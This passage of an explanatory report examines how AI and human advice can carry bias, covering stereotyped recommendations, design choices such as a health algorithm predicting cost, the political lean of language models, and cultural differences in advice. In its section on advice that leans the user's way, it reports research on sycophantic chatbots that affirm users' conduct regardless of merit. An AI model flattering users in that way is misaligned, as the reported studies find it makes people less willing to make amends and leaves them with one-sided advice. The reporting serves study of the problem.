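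Advice that went against stereotypes reversed people's bias less strongly than stereotypical advice amplified it. Allan and colleagues divided the bias in people's choices by the bias in the recommendations. In their second experiment, this gave 46% for stereotypical advice and 29% for advice that went against stereotypes. Part of that gap arises because people already leaned towards the stereotype. In an invented example, people begin with a stereotyped lean of 0.2, the advice leans by 2 in either direction, and people move 0.7 towards it. They end at 0.9 with the stereotypical advice, which is 45% of its lean, and at −0.5 with the opposite advice, which is 25%.

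People did resist some advice against stereotypes. For men's faces, they were less willing to accept typically female traits than typically male ones, but for women's faces they accepted both equally readily. Allan and colleagues suggest that decades of equality campaigns have challenged stereotypes of women more than those of men. Explanations seemed to help advice against stereotypes. The share for this advice was 45% with GPT-3.5's descriptions, compared with 29% for traits alone, while the share for stereotypical advice did not rise significantly. This comparison is only suggestive because it is between separate experiments with different numbers of traits.

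Participants made all these choices with the recommendations on screen, and nobody tested whether they saw men and women differently afterwards. Reversing a stereotype replaces one bias with another, so the neutral descriptions are more useful to someone who wants to reduce bias. They reduced it in one of two experiments.

### Advice that leans the user's way

In the experiments so far, the advice did not depend on what the user already thought. But chatbots can adapt to the user, and many are sycophantic, meaning they tend to side with or flatter the user regardless of merit. Such advice might strengthen whatever bias each person already has. The results of two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether it does.

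*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on conflicts between people, with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which readers of a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot's instructions, given in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, were to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

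After the live chats, people who had used the approving chatbot rated themselves as more in the right than people who had used the disapproving one, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger for the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after an approving reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one.

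In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 people each complete ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided immediately, talked to a ChatGPT-style chatbot first, or talked first to a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 standard deviation gap among those who didn't chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would widen.

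| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A personal conflict, imagined or real | 30 tasks, most of them economic |
| Outcome | Ratings of being right and of willingness to make amends | Decisions, most with real money at stake |
| AI | Approved of the user's conduct | Ordinary chatbot, or a more sycophantic one |
| Compared with | An AI that disapproved | No chat |

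Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the comparison group. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. They had no group without advice and none that got neutral replies, which they found people often took as approval. Their results would look the same whether the approving chatbot made people surer of themselves, the disapproving one made them less sure, or both. So the results show that the AI's stance matters, but not whether asking a sycophantic chatbot makes people more self-righteous than asking nobody.

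The studies agree on the effect of additional sycophancy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting considerations to 77% and eliminated nearly all of the convergence, but it still did not push people further apart than having no chat.

The effect of advice also depends on the task. A chatbot that helps with a tax estimate is given the whole problem and can supply facts the user lacks. The ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with a correct answer. A chatbot that is given only one side of a quarrel can add much less, and Cheng and colleagues found that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake. An experiment on real conflicts that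 included a group given no advice would settle more than either study alone.

Convergence also doesn't mean that the advice was unbiased. If a chatbot pushed everyone towards riskier investments by the same amount, the gap between cautious and bold investors wouldn't change, and Conlon and Schwardmann's main measure would show no effect. Their study tests whether AI strengthens people's existing leanings, so it provides little evidence about a bias that one system passes to all its users, as in the face and hiring experiments.

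Cheng and colleagues report that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, which almost certainly means 49 percentage points more often. On forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the human rate was 0% and the models' was 51%, a difference that can't be expressed as a relative increase. On general requests for advice, the human rate was 39% and the reported difference was 48, and 48 and 51 average about 49. If these differences are in percentage points, the models affirmed users about 87% of the time on general advice, rather than the 58% that a relative increase would give. These rates count only replies that clearly took a side, which the typical model gave to 885 of the 3,027 requests.

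### Who questions biased advice?

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation for their result is that people expect flattery and allow for it, much as an employer reads a reference letter knowing that most are kind. In simplified form, suppose the chatbot's information points to an answer x, and it shifts its advice by an amount s towards the user's leaning. A user who expects a shift of e subtracts it and is left with

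x + (s − e)

If users correctly anticipate how sycophantic the chatbot is, the flattery cancels out and only the information affects them. If the chatbot is more sycophantic than they expect, the extra flattery pushes them back towards their original leaning. This fits the weaker convergence with the more sycophantic chatbot. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less. But regular users may differ in other ways, and the study did not measure what participants expected.

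Distrusting an AI's advice seems to offer only limited protection from its bias. Wilson and colleagues found that the bias could still sway people in some circumstances, even when they considered the AI's recommendations poor or unimportant. Brookings' commentary *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short, because people cannot adequately spot and correct the bias. In Cheng and colleagues' studies, neither demographics nor personality accounted for the effect of sycophancy. Approving replies had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective and, in one experiment, on those with a more positive attitude to AI. But the slant was hard to spot, since participants called the approving and disapproving chatbots objective about equally often, according to the preprint.

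### Do AI advisers sway people more than human ones?

In the face experiment, the label "AI" made people far more likely to switch. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test in which 801 people read identical replies labeled as written by either an AI or a person. Participants trusted the reply more and rated it more highly when they thought a person had written it, but the label did not significantly affect how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

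The tasks may explain this, since people have some reason to think a computer is better at averaging 12 faces in half a second, and less reason to think it understands a family quarrel. The "AI" label did not make people more resistant in either experiment, so telling users that advice comes from an AI is unlikely to protect them. Even where an AI reply has no more influence than a human one, people may get a more one-sided set of replies from AI, because the models affirmed users about twice as often as humans did when responding to general requests for advice.

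## How do designers' own assumptions get into the advice?

Even with complete and accurate data, someone has to decide what counts as good advice. Records can show how many people follow a piece of advice and how many benefit, but not whether it is better to reach many people with weak advice or a few with strong advice. Designers settle such questions, perhaps without realising it, when they choose what a system should maximise, what it should measure and which options it can offer.

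A system can be biased even if its designers aren't prejudiced. They may have a blind spot, meaning an assumption whose consequences nobody on the team noticed, or the company may earn more from a choice that serves users badly. A team may fix a blind spot as soon as someone points it out, but a company has a reason to keep a choice that makes money.

### Choosing between two pieces of advice

Suppose a health app can advise people with back pain either to take a short daily walk (advice A) or to do a demanding set of exercises (advice B).

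| | People who follow it | Followers it helps | Everyone it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice A | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Advice B | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Advice B in a second community | 30% | 80% | 24% |

A designer who wants as many people as possible to follow the advice, or to be helped by it, picks A. A designer who wants the advice to work for those who follow it picks B. More data would make the percentages more precise, but these designers would still disagree.

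The goal of helping as many people as possible also rests on assumptions, though it may sound neutral. Out of 100 people who see advice A, 60 make the effort to follow it and 18 benefit. With advice B, 20 make the effort and 16 benefit. If effort counts as a burden, B does more good overall once the burden of following either piece of advice exceeds a twentieth of the benefit of being helped.

Which advice helps more people also depends on who the users are. In the second community, more people are willing to do the exercises, so B helps 24% of everyone, while A, if it works as before, still helps 18%. B helps more people than A when more than 22.5% of people will follow it. A designer who tested the app only in the first community would give the second one the less effective advice, even with no opinion about the people who live there.

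Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020), in *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, asked people in the United States to choose between two designs for an app that gave advice on reaching an airport, investing for retirement, training for a run or living more healthily. In one version, the demanding advice gave followers a 90% chance of success but only 15% of users would follow it, while the easier advice gave followers a 15% chance and 90% of users would follow it. Another version used 60% and 45%. Of the 817 people in the main analysis, 80.5% preferred the demanding advice. That share was about 90% for the airport route and 74% for both running and healthier living. The preference hardly changed when the researchers asked people to answer as a developer, as a user or as a judge of which advice was more ethical.

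In each version, the two designs would have led almost the same number of users to success, about 13.5% of users in one version and 27% in the other. The study therefore shows which design people prefer when the totals are nearly equal, but not whether they would accept a lower total, as a designer who picks B in the first community must. The participants were also paid online workers rather than real developers. Some of those in the developer role chose the easier advice to attract more downloads, and others chose the demanding advice to earn better reviews. So a commercial motive can favour either design, depending on whether the company wants new users or satisfied ones.

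### When cost stands in for need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a case in which the designers' choice of a stand-in for medical need affected who got help. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients whose risk scores from the algorithm were in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol others above the 55th percentile.

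The researchers compared these scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

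The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted the cost of each patient's care accurately. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that health care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include difficulty in getting to a doctor, lower trust in the health system and doctors' own biases. As when pain medication is used to measure pain, even perfect predictions of cost would have underestimated Black patients' needs.

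To test how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new versions of the algorithm in the same way but with different targets. They then looked at the 3% of patients each version ranked highest.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
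| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A designer could defend any of these targets. All three versions did reasonably well at identifying expensive patients and ill patients, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first version to the last. The share in the last version is a better guide to what a new target can achieve than the 46.5% in the simulation, because the simulation relied on knowing how ill patients would turn out to be.

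The choice to predict costs seems to have been mainly an oversight. The company did have a commercial reason for it, because the care programme was partly meant to save money. But non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar tools, which suggests that profit was not the main cause. The company repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost. At equal risk scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients under the old target and 7,758 more under the new one, a fall of 84%. The study gives no evidence that the designers were prejudiced, although prejudice elsewhere in the health system may have helped to produce the gap in spending.

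Past decisions can be as misleading as past costs. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes a hiring tool that Amazon tested in 2015 and soon dropped because it favoured men. Carey Morewedge, a professor of marketing at the university, blames bias in managers' earlier hiring decisions. The article notes that women made up 39% of Amazon's workforce that year, but this figure doesn't prove his explanation because it doesn't show how many women applied or for which jobs. If he is right, the tool learned from prejudiced decisions, which its designers had mistakenly treated as a measure of merit.

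### Learning from hasty behaviour

Many systems infer what people want from their behaviour. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue that designers wrongly assume that people's choices reveal both what they would prefer on reflection and what is good for them. Netflix users, for example, tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lighter ones. A system that learns only from what they stream will recommend more of what they want in the moment and less of what they think they should watch.

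The same assumption can affect financial advice. People save more for retirement when contributions come out of future pay rises than when they come out of current pay. Morewedge and colleagues point out that an algorithm trained in the first setting would estimate that people want to save a lot, and one trained in the second that they want to save little. A savings app could then give opposite advice to similar people because their employers had set up their pension plans differently.

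Professional judgement has this problem too. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system whose makers hope to capture radiologists' considered diagnoses, but which learns to predict their on-the-spot ones.

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether hasty choices make a recommendation system more biased. They asked 981 people to pick four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested their race and gender. People with 15 minutes to decide were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the name suggested someone from their own group. For people with five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, the difference was 3.1 points. The researchers then trained one recommender on the hurried choices and another on the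 unhurried ones. The recommender trained on hurried choices ranked films with own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, gives weaker support to the idea that haste increases bias, because the men's choices showed no clear favouritism under either time limit. Recommenders trained on those choices still favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 places with the hurried data and 1.9 with the unhurried. As in the face experiment, a very small bias can grow when a system has to decide close cases, here by ranking one film above another.

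Agan and colleagues also examined two Facebook systems. News Feed orders friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, a choice users say they think about more. In the United States, 662 people shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each post. Among posts that users rated equally, News Feed placed those from friends of the user's own race an average of 1.19 places higher. The researchers found no such difference in the friend suggestions. They got a similar result with 200 people in India, where News Feed placed posts from friends of the user's own religion, Hindu or Muslim, 1.11 places higher.

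The users' own ratings showed little favouritism, so News Feed was probably not just giving people what they would choose on reflection. The results fit the idea that the system learned from hasty clicks, but they don't prove it, because the two systems differ in other ways and the researchers could not see how Facebook had built either one. The study provides no evidence that Facebook's engineers wanted to keep racial or religious groups apart. The simplest explanation is again a blind spot, that the engineers assumed people want whatever they click on.

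Commercial incentives may explain why companies keep relying on clicks after researchers have pointed out the problem. In Kellogg Insight's *Beware AI's Very Human Biases* (2026), the social psychologist William Brady describes a test of a social media algorithm that reduced the influence of extreme users. People enjoyed the platform more than they did with an algorithm designed to maximise engagement, but they engaged with it slightly less. A company that sells advertising may care more about the lower engagement. The University of California's *Three fixes for AI's bias problem* reports that Facebook's share price fell sharply in 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced a shift away from engagement. But profit can't be the whole explanation, because Morewedge and colleagues note that non-profit organisations and governments also build algorithms that serve people badly.

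### Which advice the system can offer

A system can't recommend what its designers left out. Suppose a bank builds a savings app with a list of 40 tips, and none of them is to move money to a rival that pays more interest. No user will follow that tip, so the app's records will contain no evidence that it works, however many users the app gains. The bank may have left it out to protect its profits, or the team may not have thought of it. The records would look the same in either case, so an outsider would have to ask how the team drew up the list.

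Systems can also under-recommend options that are on the list. Morewedge and colleagues explain that recommendation systems need many observations to predict accurately, so they recommend popular and established options over new or unusual ones. An option that would be excellent for a small group may therefore rarely appear, which leaves the system with little data on how good it is.

Giving users more control may not help much. Brady points out in the Kellogg Insight interview that the social network Bluesky lets people choose which algorithm orders their feed, but most stay with the default. The designers have in effect made the choice for these users.

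### What raters and written principles reward

Chatbot developers make a similar choice when they decide what preference training should reward. Suppose a smoker asks how to get through a stressful week and doesn't mention quitting. Raters told to reward respect for the user's wishes will prefer a reply that sticks to coping with stress, while raters told to reward long-term health will prefer one that brings up quitting. The resulting chatbots would give different advice even if both groups of raters followed their instructions perfectly.

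Written principles don't avoid this problem. "Respect the user's choices" and "protect the user's long-term interests" both sound reasonable, but they conflict in the smoker's case. The developers can write down which comes first, or leave the model to settle the conflict in ways they may not foresee.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for signs of such choices in politics. They asked 19 language models from several parts of the world to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked US surveillance secrets. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive. This is closer to ordinary use than a political questionnaire, because the first request doesn't ask for an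 opinion.

The answers varied with the model's origin and the language the researchers used. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with equality, human rights and minority groups. The sharpest contrasts were between US models in English and Chinese models in Chinese. The US models gave much better assessments of Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

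The paper's title goes further than this evidence supports. Buyl and colleagues compared models by company and country, but did not measure what the models' creators believe. A model's political lean could also come from its training text, national law or what the company thinks its customers want. Language clearly plays a part, because the same model gave different assessments in different languages. It may also account for some of the differences between regions, since each model answered only in the languages it supports.

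The comparison among US models avoids some of these problems, because the models come from the same country and the researchers compared their answers in English. They still differed significantly on progressive values, which suggests that companies' own choices of data and training matter. Teuken, a German model whose developers said they designed it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, stood out at the progressive end of the scale when it answered in French and Spanish.

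None of this shows that individual designers are prejudiced. Testing for that would require comparing systems built by different engineers. The models also date from 2024, although the study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* only in 2026 (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). Describing a politician is very different from advising someone about a job or a marriage. A company's choices could affect personal advice in the same way, but this study did not test that.

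### Are design choices easier to correct than human habits?

Human advisers make assumptions too, and seldom write them down. A doctor may spend less time with one kind of patient for years without noticing. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue that algorithms have an advantage because building one requires people to be far more specific about their decisions than they usually are.

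The health care case supports this argument. The researchers could identify the target, replace it and measure the result. The doctors who had the final say on many patients corrected much less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had instead picked from groups of patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3% by picking at random and 26.9% by picking those with the worst predicted health in each group.

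Designers can also correct for hasty behaviour without giving up behavioural data. Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users what they want to see, learning where their clicks differ from their answers, and adjusting everyone's rankings to match. Morewedge and colleagues support using such surveys but warn against relying on them alone, because people often can't explain their own preferences.

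People may also be more willing to see bias in a machine than in themselves. Boston University reports nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In one, participants rated Airbnb listings whose hosts had typically Black or white names, then learned how a host's race can influence ratings and judged whether a set of ratings showed this bias. They saw more bias when they thought an algorithm had produced the ratings than when they knew the ratings were their own, even when the ratings were the same. In the final experiment, participants were also more likely to correct ratings they attributed to an algorithm.

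However, participants found as much bias in other people's decisions as in an algorithm's. The benefit seems to come from judging decisions that aren't one's own, which a colleague or an auditor can also do for a human adviser. The researchers had also told participants what to look for, whereas people in the experiments on sycophancy weren't told and rarely noticed the slant. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical method for finding unjustified gaps between groups, whether a person or an algorithm made the decisions.

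The advantage of algorithms also depends on who can inspect them. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the algorithm's inputs, target and predictions as well as patients' later health, and they stress that such access is rare. Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators, Say Scientists* reports that Buyl and colleagues want regulators to make companies disclose their design choices rather than try to enforce neutrality, which may be unattainable. Disclosing the target would have revealed the main problem with a system that predicts costs. A chatbot is harder to check this way because its published principles describe what the company intended, so someone still has to test whether the advice follows them.

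## Why does good advice differ from one culture to another?

Designers who write down what counts as good advice also have to decide whom it is good for. Research on human advisers shows that cultures can differ in what people recommend, how and when they say it, and how willing others are to seek and take it. The largest measured differences are in the style and content of advice, while differences in timing and in willingness to take advice seem much smaller.

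### Three styles of advice

Psychologists asked 60 Americans, 60 Chinese and 60 Indians to write what someone should say to a friend with a dilemma. In one case, the friend had discovered that her cousin's husband was having an affair and wondered whether to tell the cousin. In the other, she was thinking of leaving a job she disliked for one at a less prestigious institution.

Nearly everyone gave advice, and it took one of three forms. An autonomous adviser says what she would do in the friend's place but stresses that the choice is the friend's. A contingent adviser sets out options that depend on the facts, such as telling the cousin unless she already knows. A direct adviser says what to do: tell her now, and get proof first. The published differences between the groups imply roughly these shares:

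| | Autonomous | Contingent | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 53% | 21% | 20% |
| Chinese | 17% | 54% | 23% |
| Indians | 12% | 12% | 70% |

The Indian participants wrote in English, which was not their first language, and this may have made their advice blunter. But the pattern also appeared in a second study, in which the Indian participants had the text in both English and Kannada. The 623 participants from the three countries read about the affair and chose which of three ready-made replies they would give. Each group favoured its own country's style. However, participants chose the advice they would give, and people who give blunt advice may not enjoy receiving it. The replies also differed in more than style, since the autonomous one began with sympathy and the contingent one suggested first finding out whether the cousin would want to know.

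The researchers also asked participants how important various motives were. The Chinese participants cared more than the others did about offering many options, and the Indians cared more about taking responsibility for guiding the friend. The Americans cared more than the Chinese did about making the friend feel capable of deciding, but not significantly more than the Indians did.

The common explanation, how far people put personal choice before duties to family and group (individualism) or the reverse (collectivism), can't fully account for these differences. The Chinese and Indian participants scored almost the same on a scale of family-mindedness (3.57 and 3.56 out of 5, against 2.81 for the Americans), yet they advised in very different ways. The researchers attribute the Chinese style to dialectical thinking, a tolerance for contradiction and for several answers being partly right.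 Chinese participants who scored higher on dialectical thinking cared more about offering options, and those who cared more about options chose the contingent reply more often. The researchers could not test this in India because answers to the questionnaire there were too inconsistent to yield a usable score.

Children may encounter these styles of advice early. In 120 picture books for three- to five-year-olds, American characters tended to encourage each other's ideas, Chinese characters tended to offer alternatives, and Indian characters tended to give instructions.

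### What people recommend

Advisers in different countries may also recommend different things. In *Content and Style of Advice in Iran and Canada*, Tavakoli gave 36 students in Tehran and 27 in Ottawa the same ten letters from young people who had problems with parents, friends, partners or in-laws. The students wrote replies, and Tavakoli sorted their suggestions by the action they recommended to the letter writer.

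| Type of advice | Iranian students | Canadian students |
|---|---|---|
| Change yourself ("Obey your parents") | 37.2% | 13.7% |
| Put up with the situation | 18.5% | 2.7% |
| Change the situation ("Move out of your parents' home") | 39.9% | 73.6% |
| Compromise | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Ask someone else for advice | 3.9% | 7.8% |

These differences are large, but they come from a small group of city students, most of them women. Changing the situation was still the most common type of advice in both countries. This type included moving out, but also milder steps such as talking to parents to change their minds.

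Tavakoli concludes that the Iranians were also more directive, because they made fewer suggestions than the Canadians (an average of 33.7 across the ten letters, compared with 39.1). This is weak evidence, since a long list of suggestions can be as directive as a short one. The Iranians also wrote by hand while the Canadians typed, which alone could explain the Iranians' shorter replies.

### Timing and the features of good advice

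The timing of advice seems to matter in much the same way in the United States and China. For *When Should Advice Be Given?* (2014), Feng had 572 American and 540 Chinese students each read a conversation in which a friend advised them about a failed exam or a badly paid part-time job. For each problem, the advice was always the same, but Feng varied whether the friend also offered sympathy or asked about the problem, and in what order.

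On a seven-point scale, students rated the advice 5.74 when it followed sympathy, 5.49 when it came before sympathy and 5.15 when the friend offered no sympathy. Asking about the problem before giving advice also helped. When the friend offered sympathy and asked questions, students rated the order of sympathy, questions, then advice at 5.68, compared with 5.14 when the questions came before the sympathy.

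The effect of sympathy on ratings of advice also did not differ significantly between Americans and Chinese students. Feng reports that the Americans responded more favourably to advice accompanied by sympathy, at 5.81 against 5.41. But they rated the advice 0.47 points higher in general, so the 0.40 gap is no sign that sympathy mattered more to them.

This result is slightly at odds with the study of advice styles, in which 9% of the Chinese replies offered emotional support, compared with 31% of the American ones. One possible explanation is that people like to receive emotional support more often than they usually give it. If so, an adviser who copied the local style would leave out something local people value.

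Two other studies found further similarities between cultures. Feng, Jang and colleagues had 248 American and 225 Chinese students read advice about a failed exam. In both groups, advice worked better when the adviser explained why it would help, showed that it was feasible, dealt with possible drawbacks and was polite. In *Examining Cultural Similarities and Differences in Responses to Advice* (2011), 262 American and 319 Chinese students recalled advice they had recently received about a personal problem. Both groups thought better of advice that seemed effective and feasible, and of advisers who seemed expert, trustworthy and likeable. However, the Americans' intention to follow the advice depended more on its content, and less on the adviser's qualities, than the Chinese students' did. The same advice could therefore be more persuasive in one country than another because of who gives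 it.

### How willing people are to seek and take advice

In theory, people in either collectivist or individualist societies could be more open to advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* notes that a wish for harmony could make collectivists more receptive, but individualist norms may encourage trust in other people, which could also make advice more welcome.

Laboratory studies usually measure how far people move towards an adviser's estimate. Someone who first guesses 1,000, hears 1,200 and settles on 1,100 has given the advice a weight of 50%. In one comparison of French and Japanese students, the Japanese students gave advice more weight. But some questions were about Western topics, such as the Empire State Building's completion date, so the Japanese students may simply have needed more help.

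*The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025) describes a test that required no local knowledge. In it, 149 German and 142 Chinese students saw several imperfect measurements of rainfall in unnamed regions and estimated the true amount. They then saw an adviser's estimate, based on other measurements, and could revise their own. The adviser had as much information as the student on average, so the best average weight to give the advice was 50%. Chinese students gave it 44% and Germans 37%. The Chinese students most often averaged the two estimates, while the Germans most often ignored the advice.

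Both groups therefore took too little advice, and the difference between them was small compared with differences between tasks. Schultze and Chen note that the average weight given to advice ranges from under 20% to almost 80% in published German studies, and from 24% to 65% in Chinese ones. They also report that the meta-analysis found no significant link between a country's individualism and how much weight its people gave to advice, although differences between the studies could have hidden a small one.

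*Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues, 2025) asked 3,517 people in 12 countries, including members of two Indigenous communities in the Amazon, how they would prefer to resolve everyday dilemmas. One was whether to spend a family's money on an orchard or a herd of animals. Another was whether to help a neighbour plant his field if doing so would harm one's own harvest. People could follow their gut feeling, think the problem through alone, take friends' advice or go with the most common advice from strangers.

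Most people in every society preferred to rely on themselves. In the first round, the share ranged from 69% in China to 87% in Slovakia. The wording in that round made taking advice unattractive, because it meant following friends even against one's own judgement. When Grossmann and colleagues removed this condition in a later round, their model's overall estimate of the preference for self-reliance was still 72%. According to Pittwire (2025), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, the research teams were most surprised by how little preferences varied between cultures.

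However, none of the study's four options was to ask parents or other relatives, whom many people would consult before friends. People who prefer to decide alone rather than follow their friends may also want information from them. Even so, the results count against the idea that people in collectivist societies generally want others to decide for them.

### Why a country average is a poor guide to one person

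In the study by Grossmann and colleagues, differences between individuals accounted for 20% of the variation in preferences, the choice of dilemma for 8%, and the sample a person belonged to for 3%. Preferences thus varied more with the person and the decision than with where the person lived.

Two groups can differ reliably on average and still overlap a lot. If the weights in the rainfall experiment followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese student would give advice more weight than a randomly chosen German student about 62% of the time. A guess based on nationality alone would be wrong the other 38% of the time. The overlap was greater for collectivism in Feng's samples, where Chinese students averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale and Americans 5.15. By the same calculation, the Chinese student would be more collectivist in about 53% of pairs.

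A pattern between countries can also disappear, or even reverse, among people within one country. The theory behind the three advice styles links the autonomous style to American individualism. But among the American participants, those who were more family-minded cared more about making the friend feel capable, which made them more likely to choose the autonomous reply.

People can also misjudge their own culture. Many participants in the 12-country study expected others in their country to ask friends for advice, and in India, Ecuador, South Korea and South Africa this was the most common expectation. Yet about 70% of those who expected others to seek advice preferred to rely on themselves. Some may have overstated their self-reliance, since participants also tended to call it the wisest choice. Even so, a person's description of what others in their culture want is not a reliable guide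 to what those people want for themselves.

### Three standards for judging advice

People can judge advice by at least three standards: whether it follows local custom, whether it serves the recipient's own considered aims, and whether it is right regardless of custom.

Suppose a 26-year-old woman's parents have introduced her to a man they would like her to marry. She is free to refuse, so the marriage would be arranged, not forced. She has met him four times and likes him, but she has doubts. Her parents want an answer by the end of the month, and she asks an adviser whether to accept. In her community, most respected advisers would tell her to accept a suitable match. The three standards lead to different advice depending on details she may not have mentioned.

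| Her situation | Local custom | Her considered aims | What is right whatever the custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to marry soon and trusts her parents' judgement | Accept | Probably accept | No objection |
| She wants to finish her studies first, and her parents would take no for an answer | Accept | Decline or ask for more time | No objection to either answer |
| Her parents threaten to disown her if she refuses | Accept | Depends on what she would choose without the threat | The threat is wrong, so help her to choose freely first |

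Advisers have good reasons to follow local custom. The woman will live with the consequences, many of which depend on how her community behaves. Local advisers may know how families check a man's character, who would help if the marriage went badly and what she would lose by refusing. An outsider who ignores this may give advice that would work only in the outsider's own country. Following custom also stops advisers from treating their own way of life as the obvious one.

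But advice is not good for her just because most people would give it. If it were, advice to submit to a forced marriage would be correct wherever enough people approved of it. It is also unclear whose custom should count. Her parents' generation, her friends and her colleagues may all expect different things, and the people with the most authority often get to say what the custom is. The 12-country study suggests that they may also be wrong about what others privately prefer.

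The second standard is what she would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts. Either answer could meet this standard, and her culture counts to the extent that it matters to her. If pleasing her parents matters greatly to her, that is a reason to accept, and nobody needs to guess it from her nationality. This standard is also the best suited to differences between individuals.

The main difficulty with this standard is that her aims may themselves reflect what others have allowed her to hope for. Someone who has never had a realistic chance of a career may sincerely say that she doesn't want one. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, and more reflection will not necessarily remove it. Another objection is that the standard is less neutral than it looks. She can give her parents' wishes as much weight as she likes, but she decides how much that is. Someone who believes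 that a marriage is properly a decision for two families would see that as taking a side. An adviser who has read only a short message, as a chatbot often has, also can't know her considered aims without asking.

Under the third standard, some acts, such as threatening the woman into marriage or hiding a serious fact about the man, are wrong even if the community approves and she has come to accept them. The case for it is clearest when custom and upbringing have both worked against her, since the other two standards may not protect her then. People who want to reform a custom from within also need this standard, because they can't appeal to what most of their neighbours already think.

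Advisers risk mistaking their own customs for universal principles. Someone from a society where couples choose each other may feel that marrying a man after four meetings is wrong, when it is only unfamiliar. This risk grows with the number of rules advisers treat as universal. A short list avoids most of the risk but leaves many questions open. If the woman is free and well informed, a rule against coercion does not settle whether she should marry this man.

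The most defensible approach is probably to use each standard for a different purpose. A short list of universal limits would rule out helping anyone to coerce or deceive her. Within those limits, the adviser would base the answer on her considered aims and use local custom to judge the likely consequences. This still leaves the decision to the woman, so it will not satisfy people who think her family should make it. It also means the adviser should usually begin with questions, such as what her doubts are and what would happen if she said no. In Feng's experiment, both American and Chinese students thought better of advice that came after such questions.

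Custom can have more influence on how the advice is given. If the woman is used to direct advice, an adviser could tell her to ask the man this week whether he would support her studies. If she prefers the autonomous style, the adviser could say that in her place he would want to know whether the man would support them. Either way, she would learn something relevant to her own aims.

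## How well does AI advice fit users outside the West?

AI models tend to give advice that puts personal choice first, even to users in countries where people usually give more weight to family and community. The advice changes somewhat when users say where they are from. It is much less clear whether either version suits them, because there is little evidence from the users themselves and the most direct attempt to measure the gap contains a serious error.

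### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

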